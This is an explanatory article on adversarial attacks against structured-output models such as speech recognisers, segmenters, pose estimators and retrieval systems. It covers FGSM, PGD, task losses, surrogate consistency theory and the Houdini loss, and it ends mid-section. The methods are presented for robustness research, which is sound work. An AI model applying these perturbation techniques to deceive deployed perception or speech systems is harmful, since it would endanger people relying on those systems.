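# Adversarial attacks on non-differentiable and combinatorial task losses

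## Structured outputs, task losses and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a procedure for finding a small change to an input that makes the model's output wrong, or makes it whatever the attacker wants. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Research on these attacks developed mainly around image classifiers, which return one label per picture, so each output is either right or wrong. Many other models return larger outputs. A speech recogniser returns a sentence, a search engine returns an ordered list, and a self-driving car's vision system returns a map with a class for every pixel.

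Engineers judge these larger outputs by measures that allow for degrees of error, such as the share of words that a transcript gets wrong. The standard attacks follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises some number fastest, but these measures have no useful gradient. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) proposed an attack aimed at the measure itself. *Houdini* and the varied work that followed share a vocabulary that comes mostly from classification.

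### The attack problem

Take a classifier, an input x and its correct label y. A loss L(x, y) is a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring this number down. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to push it up:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel or audio sample. Some attacks bound the Euclidean length of δ instead. The budget is a rough substitute for requiring that a person not notice the change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adds a defender to this maximisation, who picks parameters that keep the attacker's maximum as low as possible. Adversarial training means training on the adversarial examples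 that the attacker finds along the way.

The simplest way to attempt the maximisation takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel, and the sign of each entry indicates whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss. The method moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For example, if a three-pixel image has gradient entries 2, −1 and 0.5 and the budget is 0.01, the pixels move by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss rises by about 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.035. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more.

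Real images have many thousands of pixels, and the effects of small changes to each pixel add up. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial examples exist. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the effect of the perturbation grows as ε·m·n, while the change to any one pixel stays at ε. They changed a network's label for a photograph with a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%.

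A deep network is only approximately linear, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection Π returns any pixel that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, with a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, three upward steps take a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. The procedure is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and may repeat the run from several random points.

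Nobody knows in general how close PGD comes to the true maximum, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The local maxima they found were far apart but had very similar loss values, and no run ended with an unusually high loss. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not do much better than PGD. PGD has since become the standard attack. The conjecture concerns the value of one particular loss, the cross-entropy used in training, and the evidence for it came from classifiers.

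### What the attacker wants and knows

The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which answer the model should give. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted form of the one-step method as a single step of gradient descent on the loss for the target t. In the formula, t replaces the correct label y, and a minus sign replaces the plus because the attacker now wants to lower the loss.

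x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

A targeted attack on a classifier aims for one label among perhaps a thousand, whereas a targeted attack on a speech recogniser aims for a whole sentence, where a near miss may or may not serve the attacker's purpose. Untargeted attacks also differ when outputs have many parts, because one wrong word already makes a transcript wrong and it is then natural to ask how wrong the attacker can make it.

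Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the white-box case because it tests a system against a worst-case adversary. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

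If a service returns confidence scores, an attacker can use the scores at several nearby inputs to estimate a direction that raises the loss. This is called a zeroth-order attack because it uses only values and doesn't compute a derivative. Other services return only the final answer, which gives the attacker less information. An attacker can also avoid most queries by building adversarial examples on their own model and trying them on the target, since adversarial examples often transfer between models.

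### From input to task loss

Structured prediction is machine learning for outputs made of many interdependent parts. In *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017) point to two features that distinguish it from ordinary classification. First, the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the number of parts. Even a 100 × 100 image with two classes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible segmentation maps, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Second, mistakes differ in severity, so a map with ten wrong pixels is better than one with a thousand.

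The models in this field share a pipeline. An input x goes into a score function g(x, y), which gives a number to every candidate output y. A decoder then picks the output, usually the candidate with the highest score:

ŷ(x) = the y that maximises g(x, y)

No program can list 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidate outputs, so each task has a decoder that exploits the form of the scores. The margin is the score of the correct output minus the score of a competing one, and the decoder switches to a competitor when that margin falls below zero. A task loss ℓ(ŷ, y) compares the decoder's choice with the correct output. If the task's usual metric is higher for better outputs, the loss is one minus the metric, or its negative.

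| Task | What the network computes | What the decoder does | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Probabilities of each character for every short slice of audio | Searches for the most probable transcript | Word or character error rate |
| Semantic segmentation (a class for every pixel) | A number for each class at every pixel | Takes the highest class at each pixel | Mean intersection over union |
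| Pose estimation (locating a person's joints) | A heat map of the image for each joint | Takes the highest point of each map | Percentage of correct keypoints |
| Retrieval (ordering stored items by relevance to a query) | A vector for the query and one for each item | Sorts the items by distance from the query | Average precision, Kendall's tau |

With these pieces, the attack on a structured model reads

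maximise ℓ(ŷ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the earlier problem with L replaced by the decoder and the task loss, and Cisse and colleagues state it in this form. A targeted attack minimises ℓ(ŷ(x + δ), t) for a chosen output t.

### How the measures work

A task loss is decomposable if it can be written as a sum of separate terms, one for each part of the output or each example. Otherwise it is non-decomposable. The simplest decomposable loss is the Hamming loss, the share of positions with a wrong label. Each position contributes its own term, which no other position affects. Whether a loss is decomposable can depend on what one takes the parts to be.

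**Word and character error rate.** *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker et al., 2025) calls the word error rate (WER) the predominant metric for speech recognisers. WER is the edit distance, the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the correct text into the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. If the speaker said "turn the lights off" and the transcript reads "turn the light of", two of four words are wrong and the WER is 50%. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way using characters. In this example it is 2 out of 19, counting spaces, or about 11%.

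Extra words count as errors too, so the WER can exceed 100%. For example, transcribing "stop" as "please stop now" makes two insertions against one correct word, a rate of 200%. The rate for a whole test set is the total number of errors divided by the total number of words in the correct texts (*Beyond Word Error Rate*, 2026). This denominator does not depend on the model, so the set-level rate decomposes into a sum over recordings.

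Within one recording, the edit distance does not decompose over words. If the correct transcript is "turn the lights off" and the system outputs "please turn the lights off", the extra word shifts all the others one place later, so a position-by-position comparison would find no matches. The edit distance is only one, because it is computed from the best alignment of the two texts, which depends on all the words together. There can be more than one best alignment. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026) gives the example of "string" and "align", which are five character edits apart and have ten different alignments that achieve this minimum. There is therefore no single correct way to attribute the errors to particular letters, even though the total is fixed.

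The **intersection over union** (IoU) for one class in a segmentation map is TP / (TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of pixels correctly given that class label, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number that should have it but don't. The mean IoU over classes is the mIoU. For example, suppose an image has 10 pedestrian pixels and 90 road pixels, and a model labels 4 of the pedestrian pixels as road and 2 of the road pixels as pedestrian. The IoU is 6/12 = 0.50 for the pedestrian and 88/94 = 0.94 for the road, so the mIoU is 0.72. Pixel accuracy is 94%, but Cisse and colleagues call that measure overoptimistic on data where some classes are rare.

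Unlike pixel accuracy, mIoU does not decompose over pixels, so the effect of one wrong pixel depends on the counts in the rest of the map. In this example, one more missed pedestrian pixel would lower the mIoU to 0.67, whereas one more road pixel mislabelled as pedestrian would lower it to 0.69. The effect can also depend on other images. In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) add up the counts over all test images before computing the ratio. If a class has 90 correct pixels out of a union of 100 in one image and 1 out of 10 in another, the pooled IoU is 91/110 = 0.83, while the average of the two per-image IoUs is 0.50.

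**Percentage of correct keypoints.** A pose estimator places keypoints, mostly joints such as elbows and knees, on a picture of a person. A keypoint is correct if its distance from the true position is less than a fixed fraction of the person's head size, normally half. The PCKh is the percentage of keypoints that are correct. If the head is 40 pixels high, the limit is 20 pixels. If four joints are off by 5, 12, 19 and 21 pixels, three are correct and the PCKh is 75%.

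Cisse and colleagues list this measure as an example of a combinatorial, non-decomposable task loss. Under the definition used here, it does decompose, because each keypoint passes or fails on its own. It still has no useful gradient, since increasing the last joint's error from 21 pixels to 200 does not change the measure's value.

**Average precision and Kendall's tau.** Average precision applies to ranked lists in which some items are relevant and the rest are not. It is the average of the precisions at the positions of the relevant items, where precision is the share of items down to that position that are relevant. With relevant items in places 1 and 4, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. Moving the first relevant item to place 2 lowers it to 0.50, while moving the second to place 5 instead lowers it only to 0.70. An item's contribution depends on how many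 relevant items are above it, so the measure does not decompose over items. Mean average precision averages the measure over many queries and therefore decomposes over queries.

Kendall's tau compares two complete orderings. It is the difference between the number of pairs in the same order in both lists and the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the correct order is A, B, C, D and the model returns B, A, D, C, four of the six pairs agree and two disagree, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. Tau is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. It can be written as a sum over pairs of items, but not over single items.

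### The usual training losses

Training, like PGD, needs gradients, so developers minimise a differentiable function, called a surrogate loss, in place of the task loss. The gradient-based attacks in the following sections often start from the same surrogate losses.

Segmentation models usually train on per-pixel cross-entropy. The loss at each pixel is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class, and the overall loss is the average over pixels. A pixel with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with p = 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Klingner and colleagues also weight the classes, but their loss still has a separate term for each pixel.

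Speech recognition poses an extra difficulty because the training data include the sentence but not when each character occurs. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this by considering every possible timing. For each slice of audio, the network assigns a probability to each character and to a blank symbol. A path is a choice of one symbol per slice, and merging adjacent repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns it into a transcript. The probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that produce it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

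Suppose there are two slices, and in each the letter "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three paths produce the transcript "a": the letter twice, the letter then a blank, and a blank then the letter. Their probabilities are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24. These add up to 0.64, so the loss for "a" is −log 0.64 = 0.45. Decoding speech requires a search because choosing the likeliest symbol in each slice can miss the likeliest transcript. Here it would give two blanks and so an empty transcript, whose total probability is only 0.36.

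Pose estimators commonly learn to predict a heat map for each joint by minimizing mean squared error over all pixels. The target map is zero nearly everywhere, with a small bump at the joint's true position. The Hourglass network that Cisse and colleagues attacked uses this loss, while other pose models use cross-entropy on the same maps.

Retrieval models often train on a triplet loss. Each term involves a query, an item that matches it and an item that does not:

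max(0, d(query, match) − d(query, non-match) + c)

Here d is the distance between two vectors and c is a constant gap that the developer sets. If the match is at distance 0.8, the non-match is at 0.9 and the gap is 0.3, the loss is 0.2. Once the non-match is at 1.1 or farther, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training.

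## What gradient-based attacks optimise and where it departs from the task loss

PGD cannot directly maximise a speech recogniser's word error rate, because the gradient of that rate is zero at almost every input. An attacker who wants to raise the rate has to run PGD on a different function, and the damage depends on how closely that function tracks the word error rate.

### Why the task loss has a zero gradient

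Suppose a recording contains the words "turn the lights off", and an attacker adds a fixed noise pattern at a slowly rising volume s. The scores of all candidate transcripts change smoothly with s. The decoder returns only the highest-scoring candidate, so its output stays the same until another candidate scores higher.

| Noise volume s | Decoder's output | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | turn the lights off | 0 |
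| 0.3 to 0.7 | turn the light off | 0.25 |
| 0.7 to 1 | turn the light of | 0.50 |

The correct text has four words, so each error adds 0.25 to the rate, and no values in between are possible. The graph of the rate against s is a staircase, with a slope of zero on every step and an undefined slope at the two jumps.

The same holds for any decoder that picks the highest-scoring candidate. If the top candidate at an input x leads all the others by a positive amount, it keeps its lead in a small region around x, because the scores are continuous in x. The decoder's output is constant in that region, and so is the task loss, which depends on x only through that output. Every partial derivative of the loss at x is therefore zero. The exceptions are inputs where two candidates tie for the top, but in ordinary networks these ties form thin boundaries between regions, and an input has practically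 no chance of lying exactly on one.

When the gradient is zero, the fast gradient sign method returns a perturbation of zero, and PGD stays where it started. The task loss also doesn't show how close a jump is. Suppose the correct transcript's score lead shrinks steadily from 0.6 at s = 0 to 0.02 at s = 0.29. The word error rate is still 0 at that point. The scores contain the information the attacker needs, and surrogate losses have useful gradients because they are functions of the scores.

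Attacks on ordinary classifiers also optimise a surrogate, usually the cross-entropy, because the classification error is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient. Houdini is a surrogate too. Cisse and colleagues gave it a simple formula for its gradient, so an attacker can use it inside PGD like any other loss. Unlike the training losses that ordinary attacks use, Houdini includes the task loss as one of its factors.

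### An upper bound helps the defender

In classification, the average cross-entropy divided by log 2 (about 0.69) is an upper bound on the error rate. When a classifier is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has probability p of at most 1/2. The cross-entropy, −log p, is then at least log 2. The scaled loss is therefore at least 1 for every wrong answer and at least 0 for every right one, so its average can't be lower than the error rate. If training brings that average down to 0.05, the model gets at most 5% of the training examples wrong.

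An attacker gets no such assurance from pushing the same number up, because the error can stay at zero while its upper bound rises. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, make this point with an example that becomes concrete with ten classes. Suppose two perturbations of the same image lead to these probabilities:

| | Correct class | Strongest competitor | Output | Cross-entropy |
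|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.20 | 0.09 (all nine equal) | Correct | 1.61 |
| Perturbation B | 0.45 | 0.50 | Wrong | 0.80 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and misses the adversarial example, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the output also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

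The range of cross-entropy values compatible with both a right and a wrong answer widens with the number of classes K. A correct class with slightly more than 1/K of the probability can still rank first, and its cross-entropy is then close to log K. Cross-entropy above log K guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has less than an equal share of the probability and some competitor must have more. With two classes there is no such range, so maximising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the margin. The range runs from 0.69 (log 2) to 2.30 with ten classes and extends to 6.91 with 1,000.

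Robey and colleagues show that a better optimiser need not close the gap, using a case small enough to solve exactly. A linear classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the input (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so it correctly picks the first class. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

- Maximising cross-entropy moves the input to (0, −0.2). The scores become 0.2, 0 and 0, so the output is still correct. The cross-entropy is 0.97.
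- Minimising the margin against the third class moves the input diagonally, to about (0.57, −0.43). The scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the output is wrong. The cross-entropy is only 0.92.

More steps or restarts of PGD would not help, since the first result is already the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that PGD comes close to the best gradient attack, but their conjecture is about how high the loss goes, so it could be true here and the attack would still fail. The failure also depends on the shape of the budget. If each coordinate could move by 0.8 independently, the attacker could lower the correct score and raise one competitor's at the same time, and the maximum of cross-entropy would be an adversarial example.

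The defender's guarantee requires the true maximum of the loss over the budget, but PGD may stop below that maximum. The loss it finds may therefore underestimate the upper bound on the error, so a low loss under PGD does not establish a bound on the error.

An attacker needs a lower bound on the task loss. Cisse and colleagues constructed Houdini so that it never exceeds the task loss. If an attacker raises Houdini to 0.5 for a transcript, the word error rate is at least 0.5.

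### One margin problem per class

For classifiers, Robey and colleagues found an objective that has a gradient and no gap at all. A classifier is wrong as soon as one competitor scores higher than the correct class, that is, as soon as one margin is negative. The attacker can therefore take the competitors one at a time:

1. For each wrong class j, find the perturbation within the budget that makes the margin g(x + δ, y) − g(x + δ, j) as small as possible.
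2. Among these perturbations, keep the one with the smallest margin.

If the smallest margin is negative, the perturbation that produces it is an adversarial example. If it is positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget, because no other class can score higher than the correct one. The result holds for any score function, including a deep network. It also replaces a search over a piecewise-constant loss with K − 1 problems that each have a useful gradient. The doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes the argument as a chapter.

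The guarantee assumes exact solutions, but in practice gradient steps find only approximate ones. Robey and colleagues tested the resulting attack, BETA (best targeted attack), on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Against a network trained on PGD examples, 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 45.9%, and ten steps of BETA reduced it to 43.6%. For two other methods of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, the differences were about 3.5 points. These figures are for the best version of each network saved during training. On the final version of the PGD-trained network, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 39.5%, compared with 40.2% for BETA.

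Robey and colleagues also compared BETA with AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, on nine leading robust models. AutoAttack was slightly stronger on every model, by at most 0.17 percentage points, but BETA ran about five times faster on average. AutoAttack's targeted component alone was stronger than BETA on eight of the models and level with it on the ninth. Earlier attacks that took target classes one by one had evidently captured most of the benefit before there was a theory to explain it. For classifiers with ten classes, then, the flaw in cross-entropy is real but weakens an attack by a few percentage points at most in these tests.

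This remedy is impractical for structured outputs. A ten-word transcript from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000¹⁰ = 10⁴⁰ candidates, each of which would need its own margin problem. At a billion problems a second, the attack would take more than 10²³ years. There is also a wider range of cross-entropy values, from 0.69 to 92, that do not determine whether the prediction is correct.

A faster computer would not remove a further difficulty, which is that some wrong transcripts are worse than others, whereas in classification all wrong labels are equally wrong. Suppose the attacker raises the score of "burn a light of", which has all four words wrong, to 5.1, against 5.0 for the correct text. If "turn the light off" has also risen, to 5.3, the decoder returns that instead, and the word error rate is 25% rather than 100%. To produce the worst possible transcript, the attacker has to find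 a candidate that is very wrong and can also outscore every other candidate, but the smallest margin shows only whether some error is possible.

### Three sources of mismatch

For structured outputs, attackers optimise surrogate losses that are only loosely related to the task loss. The mismatch has three sources: which competing output the attack promotes, how it weights errors in different parts of the output, and whether the decoder works as assumed in the surrogate loss.

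The gradient of the loss determines which competitor the attack favours. For cross-entropy over whole transcripts, the gradient with respect to a competitor's score equals that competitor's current probability. If "turn the light off" has a probability of 0.30 and "burn a light of" has 0.02, the attack raises the first one's score 15 times as strongly, although the second would do four times the damage. Such an attack therefore tends to produce the mistakes the model was already close to making.

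Some surrogates do take the damage into account when choosing. One is the structured hinge loss, which Osokin and colleagues list among the common training losses for structured models:

max over ŷ of [ g(x, ŷ) + ℓ(ŷ, y) ] − g(x, y)

Suppose the correct text scores 5.0, "turn the light off" scores 4.5 and "burn a light of" scores 4.2. Adding the word error rates of the two wrong transcripts, 0.25 and 1, gives 4.75 and 5.2, so the loss selects the more harmful one. But the loss overestimates the true loss, which is the wrong direction for an attacker. Here it is 5.2 − 5.0 = 0.2, although the decoder's output is correct and the true loss is 0. Finding the maximum also requires a search over all candidates at every step, which Cisse and colleagues consider a serious drawback of training methods that work this way.

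An attack can raise sensible competitors and still weight them badly, so that it uses its budget in the wrong places. In the earlier ranked list with relevant items in places 1 and 4, moving the first of them down one place lowers average precision five times as much as moving the second. A triplet loss depends only on distances, so it does not distinguish between the two moves if each relevant item is equally far from the irrelevant one below it. In segmentation, an attack can similarly waste its budget on pixels that are already wrong.

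The third source of mismatch is the decoder. A pose estimator's training loss compares the whole heat map with its target, but the decoder uses only the location of the highest point. Suppose a map of 64 × 64 pixels matches its target perfectly, and the squared values of the bump at the joint add up to 3. Adding 0.1 to every pixel raises the mean squared error by 0.01 but does not move the peak. Moving the bump to the other side of the image ruins the prediction, but raises the error by only (3 + 3)/4096, or about 0.0015. For an attacker maximising mean squared error, the harmless change therefore raises the objective almost seven times as much as the harmful one.

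In speech, the upper bound that protects the defender holds only if the decoder maximises the same probability that the loss measures. In the earlier example with two slices of audio, the transcript "a" had a total probability of 0.64 and a CTC loss of 0.45. That loss is below 0.69, so a decoder that found the most probable transcript would have to return "a". But a decoder that takes the most likely symbol in each slice returns an empty transcript, which has a word error rate of 100%.

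### Surrogate consistency

A model's risk is its average loss over the data distribution. Statisticians call a surrogate loss consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of models whose surrogate risk approaches its lowest possible value also has a true risk that approaches its lowest possible value. Calibration is the same requirement applied at each input instead of on average, which makes it easier to check. The two are equivalent in ordinary classification when the learner can use any function.

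Cross-entropy and many other losses are consistent for ordinary classification, but they differ in how fast the guaranteed excess error shrinks as the excess surrogate risk falls. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) explains that for smooth losses such as cross-entropy, it shrinks only with the square root of the excess surrogate risk. Ignoring constants, a surrogate risk within 0.0001 of its minimum guarantees an error within 0.01 of its minimum. The hinge loss, a straight line with one kink, has a linear guarantee, so the same excess surrogate risk guarantees an error within 0.0001. The paper's proposed losses join a straight section around the decision boundary to smooth tails, which gives them both a linear guarantee and a gradient everywhere.

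The definition of consistency does not support Cisse and colleagues' suggestion that an attacker can expect to worsen the task loss by worsening a consistent surrogate. Consistency concerns a learner who changes the model to minimise the average loss, whereas an attacker keeps the model fixed and increases the loss on one input. Cross-entropy is consistent for classification, but maximising it in the ten-class example still leads to the correct answer.

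Consistency matters in adversarial training, where a developer minimises the worst surrogate loss within the budget, hoping to minimise the worst-case error too. Most of the theory covers two classes, with the true label y equal to +1 or −1. The model outputs a number f(x), whose sign is the predicted label, and the surrogate φ is a decreasing function of α = y·f(x). Cross-entropy and the hinge loss are convex in α, so their graphs never bend downwards.

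Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for the adversarial error of linear models. Where both labels are about equally likely, a convex loss favours outputs close to zero as a hedge. This leaves inputs near the decision boundary, where a small perturbation can push them across. In one of their illustrations, a linear classifier trained with a hinge loss had 10.4% of inputs close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across, compared with 1.2% for a non-convex ramp loss, which flattens out for bad mistakes.

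Bao and colleagues originally stated that a calibrated surrogate is also consistent. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) refuted this with a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. They also extended the negative result on convex losses to simple neural networks. Their setting restricts the learner to families such as linear models, and they concluded that no continuous surrogate is consistent there without assumptions about the data. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum but kept their main results. They also added that convex losses can be calibrated if the probability of each label stays a fixed distance away from one half.

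The answer changes when the learner may use any measurable function. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that, under mild conditions on φ, a surrogate is then consistent for the adversarial error exactly when

the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) over all α is less than φ(0)

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input whose two labels are equally likely, and φ(0) is the loss from an output of zero. Every convex loss fails the test because an output of zero already minimises that average. The ramp loss passes. Its φ equals 1 for α below 0 and falls linearly to 0 at α = ρ, so the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1.

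Their counterexample for convex losses uses inputs spread evenly over a ball, labels of +1 or −1 assigned by a fair coin toss, and a perturbation budget large enough to move any point in the ball to any other. A model that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, and no model can do better. A model that outputs +0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else is always wrong under attack, because the attacker moves inputs labelled −1 to the centre and inputs labelled +1 away from it. Yet with the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy), this model's adversarial surrogate risk is 0.698, against a minimum of 0.693. Shrinking both outputs towards zero brings the risk arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

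The upper bound on the error still holds here, since the surrogate risk scaled by log 2 is slightly above 1 and the error is 1. But the bound is useless because the labels are pure noise and even the best model has a high loss. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, a convex loss is consistent for a particular data distribution exactly when only one classifier achieves the lowest adversarial error, apart from differences that do not matter. The counterexample has two such classifiers, each predicting a constant label. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) bounds the excess adversarial error by the excess surrogate risk, and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves bounds for smooth adversarial losses with several classes.

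Theoretical work on surrogate losses for structured outputs has concentrated on unperturbed data. Cisse and colleagues noted in 2017 that no consistency guarantee was known for the usual surrogates, such as CTC for speech, and that one could at best hope for a high correlation with the task loss. In the same year, Osokin and colleagues showed that consistency is possible in principle by constructing a consistent convex surrogate for any task loss on a finite set of outputs. However, to come within a given distance of the best task loss, the learner may have to bring the surrogate within a distance of its minimum that shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of possible outputs. With 10⁴⁰ possible transcripts, no realistic amount of training data would be enough.

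They found that efficient learning requires both suitable restrictions on the scores and a task loss that gives credit for partly correct outputs, such as the Hamming loss. An inconsistent surrogate can be the better choice, since it may reach moderate accuracy exponentially faster than a consistent one.

More recent work has improved the guarantees for some task losses. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) gives a linear guarantee whose constant is initially the number of possible outputs, which makes the guarantee vacuous for most structured tasks. The paper then uses the geometry of the task loss to replace that number with a dimension. For 20 yes-or-no labels under the Hamming loss, there are about a million possible outputs, but the dimension is around 20. Mohri and Zhong observe that the structured hinge loss and the usual log-likelihood often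 lack guarantees even for the Hamming loss, and they prove linear guarantees for structured versions of their own surrogates. Their method also trained 23 times faster than the structured hinge loss on a sequence-labelling task with a large vocabulary.

Guarantees for the Hamming loss do not carry over to non-decomposable measures such as the word error rate or mean intersection over union.

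## Houdini: the loss, its gradient and the experiments

Houdini can handle non-decomposable measures because the attacker never has to differentiate them. The loss multiplies a smooth function of the model's scores by the task loss of one wrong output. Cisse and colleagues tested it on pose estimation, semantic segmentation and speech recognition. In most of their comparisons, it did more damage than the training loss, or did the same damage with less noise. However, the task loss has a smaller role in the formula than they suggest, so it is unclear what produced these gains.

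### The loss and its gradient

Let y be the correct output, c a competitor, and m = g(x, y) − g(x, c) the margin between them. The Houdini loss is

H = P(γ > m) · ℓ(c, y)

Here γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first factor is the probability that γ exceeds the margin. This probability is close to 0 when the correct output is far ahead, 1/2 at a tie, and close to 1 when the competitor is far ahead. The attacker calculates it from a formula, without sampling γ. The second factor is the task loss of the competitor.

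Suppose a speaker says five words. The correct transcript scores 3.0, and a competing transcript with two wrong words scores 2.5, so the margin is 0.5 and the task loss is 2/5 = 0.4. A standard normal variable exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.3085, so the Houdini loss is H = 0.3085 × 0.4 = 0.123.

With the competitor held fixed, H depends on the input only through the two scores. A small fall in the margin raises the probability by the size of the fall times the height of the bell curve at m. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the input:

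∇ₓH = (1/√(2π)) · e^(−m²/2) · ℓ(c, y) · ( ∇ₓg(x, c) − ∇ₓg(x, y) )

Backpropagation computes the bracket, which is the direction that raises the competitor's score and lowers the correct output's score. The number in front of the bracket, the gradient factor, is 0.352 × 0.4 = 0.141 in the example. Cisse and colleagues state the same result in terms of scores, writing that the derivative of H is this factor with respect to the competitor's score, the negative of this factor with respect to the correct output's score, and zero with respect to every other candidate's score.

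The table shows how both quantities change with the margin when the task loss is 0.4.

| Margin | Probability | Houdini loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.123 | 0.141 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| −0.5 | 0.691 | 0.277 | 0.141 |
| −2 | 0.977 | 0.391 | 0.022 |

The gradient is largest when the two scores are nearly tied. At a margin of 6, it is almost 60 million times smaller than at 0.5. Cisse and colleagues expect the two scores to be close in a trained network, which would put the exponential near 1. But an accurate model can have large margins, and their size also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the decoder's outputs, but it turns a margin of 0.6 into 6.

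A small gradient factor does not affect a step that uses only the gradient's sign, unless the factor is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning, that happens at a margin of about 15.

### While the output is still correct

In the published definition, the competitor is the decoder's output ŷ. Cisse and colleagues point out that Houdini is then a lower bound on the task loss, since a probability never exceeds 1. When the decoder returns a wrong output, Houdini is also at least half the task loss, because the wrong output scores at least as high as the correct one, so the margin is at most 0 and the probability is at least 1/2.

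Under this definition, H and its gradient are zero as long as the decoder returns the correct output, because the task loss is zero. Attackers usually start from an input that the model handles correctly, so they have no gradient to follow for the first step. After the first error there is a gradient, but following it only widens the wrong output's lead over the correct one. H then rises towards the task loss of that output, and the gradient does not favour outputs with a higher task loss.

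Cisse and colleagues avoid the first problem by letting the attacker supply a different output, such as the second-highest scorer. This restores the gradient but loses the guarantee. In the five-word example, the decoder still returns the correct transcript, so the true word error rate is 0, yet H is 0.123. An H of 0.5 guarantees a word error rate of at least 0.5 only if the decoder returns the output the attacker supplied.

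*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of attacks by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), describes Houdini more favourably, stating that its gradient still points towards a smaller score gap when a perturbation has not changed the measure. That is true if the attacker has supplied a wrong competitor or the output is already wrong, but under the published definition it is false when the output is correct.

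### The targeted form

In a targeted attack, the desired output t takes the place of the correct one, and the decoder's current output is the competitor. The attacker now minimises

P(γ > g(x, t) − g(x, ŷ)) · ℓ(ŷ, t)

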